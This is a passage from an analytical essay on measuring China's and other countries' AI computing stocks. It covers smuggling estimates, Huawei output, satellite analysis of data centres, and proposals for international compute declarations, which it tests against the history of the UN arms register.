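Epoch AI's wider estimate is that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate relies largely on public indictments and journalism, which cover smugglers who were caught or noticed. C4ADS, which used six months of government records, also thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the diversion. Neither source covers Chinese customers' use of data centres abroad, which American rules generally permitted when Epoch AI made its estimate.

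The United States has since moved to control part of that route by requiring licences, from 16 November 2026, for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The rule's title refers to remote access. The licences should give the American government better records of what goes to those five countries, but a record of where a chip went does not show who uses it remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to know how China uses rented computing, the United States would need a scheme requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

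### Huawei replaces imports

China is also making more of its own chips. Epoch AI's latest estimates, updated in September 2026, compare Huawei with Nvidia.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026 | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. That share reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges. If China declared its production in numbers of chips, its industry would look more than six times as large relative to Nvidia as it would if China declared in H100 equivalents (H100e).

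Still, 880,000 H100e in one year is a lot compared with a national stock of around 2 million. Nearly all of it should stay in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed selling the chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, by rated speed, during a pause in Nvidia's official exports to the country. Records of the legal chip trade alone would have suggested that China's build-up had stalled. The arms register similarly understated India's build-up once India was assembling fighters at home.

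A record of complete chips would also miss foreign parts used in Chinese chips. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's stockpile at over 2.9 million TSMC dies. For 2026, Epoch AI expects about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or about a third of the year's output, to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

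Production figures can also be ambiguous. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across its whole range, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Each 910C contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies could mean as few as 800,000 finished chips, and a reader who mistook dies for chips could count up to twice as many chips as there are. Estimates for 2025 agree more closely, with SemiAnalysis projecting 805,000 Huawei chips, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. But the two numbers may not be independent, because Epoch AI relies significantly on research published by firms like SemiAnalysis.

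Transfer records are still useful when a country makes its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A sale of that size would dominate China's stock and would appear in both export licences and Nvidia's accounts.

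### What governments publish or collect

China publishes a national total for its computing power, unlike for its tanks and ships. At a conference in 2025, it announced a total of 788 EFLOPS as of June that year, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, here with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at roughly a thousandth of an EFLOPS at that precision, so the official total is about 800,000 H100e.

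That is far below Epoch AI's estimate of around 2 million. Part of the difference is timing, since Epoch AI's figure is for December. The market research firm IDC projected that the official total would reach 1,037 EFLOPS by then, or about 1.05 million H100e, but Epoch AI's figure is still nearly twice that. If the official count leaves out smuggled chips, the gap is much smaller, because subtracting the 660,000 smuggled chips lowers Epoch AI's figure to about 1.3 million. The official count may also omit some private data centres, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. The published total isn't detailed enough to show which of these explains the gap.

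Computing totals are also easy to misread because they may be stated at different numerical precisions. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's programme to build data centres in its western regions had a 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS, stated at 32-bit precision. An H100 is about fifteen times faster at 16-bit AI work than at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so comparing that target with the 2025 total of 788 EFLOPS is meaningless without converting. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, more than twelve times the 2025 total if both use the same precision.

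The European Union collects information on data centres for energy policy. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report data each year to an EU database, including their energy and water use. They don't have to report how many AI chips they have, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024. The public sees totals by country.

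A data centre's power use is a poor substitute for a count of its chips. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts for an estimated 81,000 H100e, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee uses 1,246 megawatts for 1,475,000. At those rates, 100 megawatts might mean about 48,000 H100e with Huawei's older chips or 118,000 with the newest American ones. An ordinary data centre using the same power might have hardly any AI chips.

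The United States came closest to requiring by law that AI computing stocks be declared. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, along with its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10²⁰ calculations per second in a single data centre, which takes about 50,000 H100 chips for 8-bit calculations or 100,000 for 16-bit ones. The department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

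Even in force, the order would not have produced a national total, because a company with forty separate sites of 40,000 H100s each could have owned 1.6 million H100e without reporting any of it. The licensing rules of November 2026, as WireScreen describes them, cover shipments to five foreign countries and do not restore reporting on domestic clusters. The Federal Register would show whether the Commerce Department has since requested such reports on another legal basis.

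### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Outsiders can check some of this without any government's help. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They worked from the outside of the buildings inwards:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat these could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They left out a group of similar buildings with few cooling towers, which were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.
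2. They looked for signs of activity. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in the images, and one cooling tower appeared to give off water vapour. Three of the four buildings were running.
3. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted the chips into 81,000 H100e.

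Much of the uncertainty comes from the last steps of the estimate, because satellite images can show cooling towers but not chips. If Horinger's 170 megawatts fed chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100e, but Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is about 3 to 13 percent of the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 at the time, before allowing for any error in the Colossus 2 figure.

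The ratio also goes out of date quickly. Later in November, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the ratio to about 5.5 percent. But Horinger's fourth building should start up in December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), bringing the site to 104,000 H100e and the ratio back to about 7 percent. A yearly declaration would also go out of date quickly. If a country's stock doubles every seven months, a year-end total published the following July covers only half of what the country has by then.

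The ratio between the two sites is a poor guide to the ratio between the two countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs and domestic production data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That gives China about one-seventh as much as the United States, twice the ratio between the two sites. Chinese computing seems to be spread over more and smaller data centres. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has about 4 percent of the rough national total for the end of 2025.

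That spread makes it hard to build up a national total from satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covered 46 percent of world AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are American. When the database had 86 sites, three were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, warned that the Chinese figures should be read as lower bounds.

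Sales estimates cover more of the world but are less precise about where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company earnings, analysts' estimates and news reports, which are most detailed for American companies listed on a stock exchange. An outsider can therefore get a fair idea of the US total by adding up sales and checking the sum against visible buildings. Estimates for China depend on guesses about Huawei's output and about smuggling, and the range of the smuggling estimate alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, more than China's official total for June 2025.

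## Proposals to declare national compute stocks, tested against the arms record

China publishes a figure for its total computing power, but with too little detail for another government to check. As of early December 2026, no government was known to have offered to declare its chips, data centres or total computing power to other governments on agreed terms. The detailed proposals come from researchers.

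The United States and China have agreed to something narrower. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after a second meeting in November, he said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these accounts mentions counting chips.

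At the same November summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A register would not constrain anything by itself, but the United States looks unlikely to support a worldwide one for now.

### What the proposals ask governments to declare

Four works published in 2025 go furthest in proposing that states declare their compute stocks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most specific proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The other three are *Verifying International Agreements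 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), mostly from the research organisation RAND; *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), led from Oxford; and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), from Cambridge.

| Proposal | What a government declares | Who receives it | How others check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips in every cluster above 16 H100e | A technical body under a US–Chinese council | Inspectors, sales records, satellites, power data, whistleblowers |
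| Baker and colleagues | The models, data and code run on large clusters | Other parties, through tools that keep the contents confidential | Chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
| Harack and colleagues | Coded records of what data centres computed | The other state, through a neutral data centre that both have inspected | Monitored hardware, plus intelligence to find undeclared sites |
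| Belfield | Chips by unique identifier, and data-centre usage | A chip registry and an international AI agency | Trial audits and inspections |

The MIRI draft would require far more than the arms register ever has. Governments would have to submit their first list within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country. The list would extend to equipment that a start-up might own, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. These rules would support a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

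Baker and colleagues are concerned with how states use chips, but checking this requires knowing how many each state has. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips, and the work it reports would occupy only 60,000. If it declares them all, inspectors will ask what the other 40,000 were doing. It can avoid the question by declaring only 60,000. The proposal therefore includes a search for hidden data centres as well as checks on known ones. Several of its technical tools still have to be made secure against a determined government, whereas whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner.

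*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Six would track chip production, and five would have governments or companies report how they use their computing power. Most of these designs resemble the European arms treaty more than the arms register, because their declarations are meant to show that a state is obeying a rule.

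Simpler reporting has a minor place in this literature. *OHGOOD*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, would have an international non-profit body keep a register of AI chips and their owners. Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical scenario leading to their treaty. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about chips, then exchange confidential yearly reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries would begin volunteering the number of their large data centres. Scher and colleagues say one step governments could take now is to share the locations of large data centres with other countries that have sizeable AI capabilities.

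### Do the reasons for withholding arms data apply to chips?

The fear of exposing weakness also applies to chip stocks. A missile total shows how long a country could keep fighting, but chips are not used up, so their total shows how fast the country could train a model. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100e could complete 10²⁴ calculations in a little over a day, while 1,000 would need almost twelve days. A government that is behind may not want a rival to know by how much. China has another reason not to declare its stock, because a total that included smuggled chips would show American officials how many had got past their export controls.

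But governments also like to look strong in AI, as China's computing target for 2030 suggests, so a declaration could overstate or understate a country's compute stock.

The unequal burden on importers and producers changes more between arms and chips. The United States makes most of its own weapons, so arms transfer records show little of what its forces acquire. But Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, attributes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones to one company, TSMC. Border records would therefore show much of what American companies acquire. Because China has Huawei, it is the large holder best placed to move its supply out of those records, so this time the complaint about unfairness might come from the United States.

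Taiwan's role could also revive the dispute that kept China out of the arms register for about a decade. Taiwan would be the main exporter in a chip register, so leaving it out would remove most of the data. Scher and colleagues point to a possible model in nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

Low priority seems a weaker explanation for the United States and China, whose presidents discuss AI in person. It could still stop most other countries from reporting, since they have few AI chips and their foreign ministries already neglect a similar form on weapons. Even governments that care about AI can lose focus on reporting. The American order on reporting large computing clusters lasted fifteen months and never produced a final rule.

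Missing records are a more credible reason for not declaring chips than for not declaring tanks, because an army can count its tanks but a government may not know what private companies have bought. In 2023 the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its national AI computing capacity. The companies do have records, and even outsiders can trace many chips through public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, or 78 percent, though it had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. (Epoch AI's later figure of 46 percent measures computing power, so it isn't directly comparable.) A government that can legally demand sales records should do better than that. A government without records therefore has good reason to pass a domestic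 reporting law before declaring its stocks, but little reason to refuse indefinitely.

The last problem, that totals reveal little about use, is worse for chips. A report of eight warships at least identifies eight military ships, whereas the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a model the next. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report lists three things worth knowing to check an agreement: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do. A stock declaration covers at most the first. A total does set an upper limit on how much training a country can do in a year, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a limit that is reassuring one year may not be reassuring the next.

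### Private owners, ageing figures and possible targets

Unlike tanks, which armed forces own, most AI chips belong to companies. If one company has most of a country's chips, publishing the national total would nearly reveal that company's total, which would be useful to its competitors. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without states or firms exposing their secrets. Those tools mainly protect the models and data on the chips. They do not help a company hide how many chips it has, because a stock declaration discloses the number of chips.

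Chips are used mostly for civilian purposes, which should make disclosure easier if Russia's record on plutonium is a guide. But turning civil plutonium into a weapon takes time and special plants, while an army can rent a civilian data centre or take it over. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. A government with such plans may treat even the country's commercial data centres as part of its military reserve.

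Declared compute totals would go out of date quickly. A country that keeps pace with world growth adds a third to its stock in the 90 days between updates under the MIRI draft. After two years, a declared total would be only about 9 percent of what the country then had. A country could therefore publish its figures two years late and reveal little about its present strength, which an army that still uses forty-year-old tanks could not do. But figures that old would also do little to reassure a rival worried about the current year.

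Disclosing where chips are located could be the most dangerous part of a compute declaration for the country making it. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips into fewer sites, partly because such sites are easier to monitor and to disable if a member keeps breaking the agreement. India and Pakistan, by contrast, exchange lists of nuclear sites on the understanding that neither will attack them. A government that received the MIRI draft could reasonably conclude that the sites it declared would become targets.

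Harack and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the risk. Governments could keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. Researchers could also explore data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while still allowing monitoring. Satellites can already see the largest sites, so those sites have little secrecy left to lose.

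### Should chip transfers come first?

Several proposals start with movements of chips and leave fuller disclosure for later. Harack and colleagues list better tracking of AI chips and chipmaking equipment among the first steps that states could take together. Belfield would begin with unique identifiers and a registry, and follow the chain of custody afterwards. Neither sets out the whole case for reporting transfers before stocks, but it can be put together from this literature and the arms record:

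1. At least two parties know about every chip transfer, so a false report is easy to catch.
2. A few companies make the chips and their main parts, so good records already exist.
3. Stocks grow so fast that a few years of transfer reports would cover nearly everything a country has.
4. Transfers reveal less than stocks, so more governments would agree to report them.
5. Governments that have got used to reporting transfers will later agree to declare stocks.

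Cross-checking works for legal sales between countries. It does nothing for home-made chips or rented computing, and smugglers take care to defeat it.

The point about existing records is sound for now. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the fast memory. But Scher and colleagues caution that China's own supply chain is emerging. As Huawei grows, foreign companies' records will cover less of China's computing stock.

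The best argument for starting with transfers is that national stocks are growing quickly, so the chips a country had before reporting began soon become a small part of its total. But growth helps only if the reports cover all new chips. If legal imports were only about half of what a country added each year, as in the earlier example of a national stock, transfer reports would omit the other half every year.

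The arms register supports the claim that more governments will report transfers, but not the claim that reporting of stocks will follow, since that has still not happened after 35 years. Starting with transfers may even have made the next step harder, because large producers were comfortable reporting only transfers and the consensus rule let any one of them block an expansion. A proposal to begin with chip transfers and review the matter later would repeat this approach.

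A supporter could answer that chips hardly need a second step, since growth makes the opening stock irrelevant. That answer works only if governments report domestically made chips from the start. The tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten describe includes these chips, because it follows each new chip from the factory to the data centre, whether or not it crosses a border. The equivalent for the arms register would be to treat national procurement the same way as transfers, which the expert groups have never agreed to do. "New chips first" is therefore a better plan than "transfers first", but it depends on China reporting Huawei's output, and as far as the evidence shows, China has never reported its national procurement of arms to the UN.

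The founding text could also set the date of the second step. Stock declarations could begin in the third year unless every member agreed to cancel them. A single opponent could then no longer block the declarations by withholding consent. It could still leave or never join, but other governments would at least see it do so.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's system, most existing chips are declared when a state joins, and tracking covers new ones afterwards. If the tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once. A state also needs to declare its whole stock only once, because complete yearly figures for additions and retirements are enough to keep the total current. The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging, since Britain and the United States have each published figures that covered military material without promising to repeat them.

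The weak point of a declaration scheme would be a false opening declaration, in which a state leaves out some of the chips it already holds. Those hidden chips become a smaller share of the total as the stock grows, but they may not become less dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, and that finding hidden chips would then be the first task to become unmanageable. Satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

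### Other designs

Requesting stocks and transfers together would avoid the long wait for a second step and give other governments all the numbers they need to check whether the declarations add up. However, fewer states would probably join. Equal treatment also does not keep members reporting, as the inter-American convention showed.

A closed exchange between a few states suits the politics of late 2026 better. The United States and China already have a dialogue, and rivals do give each other information they withhold from everyone else, as they do under the Vienna Document and in the lists that India and Pakistan exchange. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practice, unlike arms control, and should leave export controls aside. An exchange of chip totals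 would be hard to separate from export controls, because the controls are meant to limit China's total. Other countries would also learn nothing from the exchange, because only the United States and China would see the figures.

A government could declare a range, such as 800,000 to 1.6 million H100e. This would protect companies' figures better than an exact total, but would be less useful to foreign analysts who want to test their methods. If each band were twice as wide as the one below it, a country whose stock grew at the global rate would still move up a band about every seven months, so the trend would remain visible. A range is useful only if it is narrower than rivals' existing estimates or rules out part of them.

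Others can check a list of sites one by one, as inspectors did under the European treaty. A government could give away little by listing only sites that satellites can find anyway, but such a list would leave out every small cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the MIRI report behind the summary mentioned above, has an appendix whose title advises governments to track AI chips, not data centres. Listing sites also creates the greatest need for a promise not to attack them, and no such promise for data centres has accompanied these proposals.

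Declaring civil stocks only would follow the plutonium guidelines, the one arrangement that Russia has kept to throughout the war in Ukraine. It would let armed forces leave their own machines undeclared. But chips can switch between civil and military use much more easily than plutonium, and China stopped declaring its civil plutonium at about the time its civil plants began to matter militarily. A government could likewise stop declaring its chips once it saw its commercial data centres as a strategic reserve. Civil declarations would still cover most of the world's computing power, whereas plutonium declarations leave out the military material that rivals fear most.

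### One declaration under two designs

Suppose a country has the following AI chips on its territory, and a rival estimates the year-end total at between 700,000 and 1.5 million H100e.

| | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600 |
| Legal imports | + 220 |
| Chips made at home | + 150 |
| Smuggled chips | + 60 |
| Retirements | − 30 |
| **Closing stock** | **1,000** |

Three large sites hold 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 H100e. Twelve others hold 20,000 each, and three of those twelve belong to the armed forces. The remaining 160,000 are in small clusters around the country.

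If a public form requests stocks and transfers together, the country fills in every line of the form, which has no line for smuggling. Under a confidential site list, the country gives its rival the location and capacity of each site above 10,000 H100 equivalents.

| What the rival learns | Public totals | Confidential site list |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock | 1,000,000 | At least 840,000 |
| Growth over the year | 400,000 | Nothing until the next list |
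| Made at home | 150,000 | Nothing |
| Smuggled | 60,000, by subtraction | Nothing |
| Largest site | Nothing | 300,000 |
| Military sites | Nothing | Three locations |

The public totals reveal the smuggling, even though nobody asked about it. The reported figures account for a closing stock of only 940,000, so the other 60,000 chips must have come from somewhere else. The country could hide this by reporting 210,000 domestically made chips instead of 150,000, and no foreign record would contradict it. This is unlikely to reassure the rival, which would then think the country's factories make 40 percent more chips than they do.

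The site list is easier to check, since the rival can compare each entry with satellite images. It is also more informative about the immediate danger. For example, a rival might worry about a training run of 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a rival who knows only the total has to allow for all one million H100e working together and finishing the run in about 12 days. The site list shows that the largest single site would need 39 days. But Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train one model across distant data centres with little loss of speed. The fifteen listed sites together would then need only 14 days, so the list would reassure the rival little more than the total does.

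The country will prefer the site list if it relies on smuggled chips and the totals if it fears an attack. China may have both worries. Publishing only the closing stock, as a range of 800,000 to 1.6 million, would address both worries. But the rival already believed the figure lay between 700,000 and 1.5 million, so it could rule out only the lowest eighth of its estimate.
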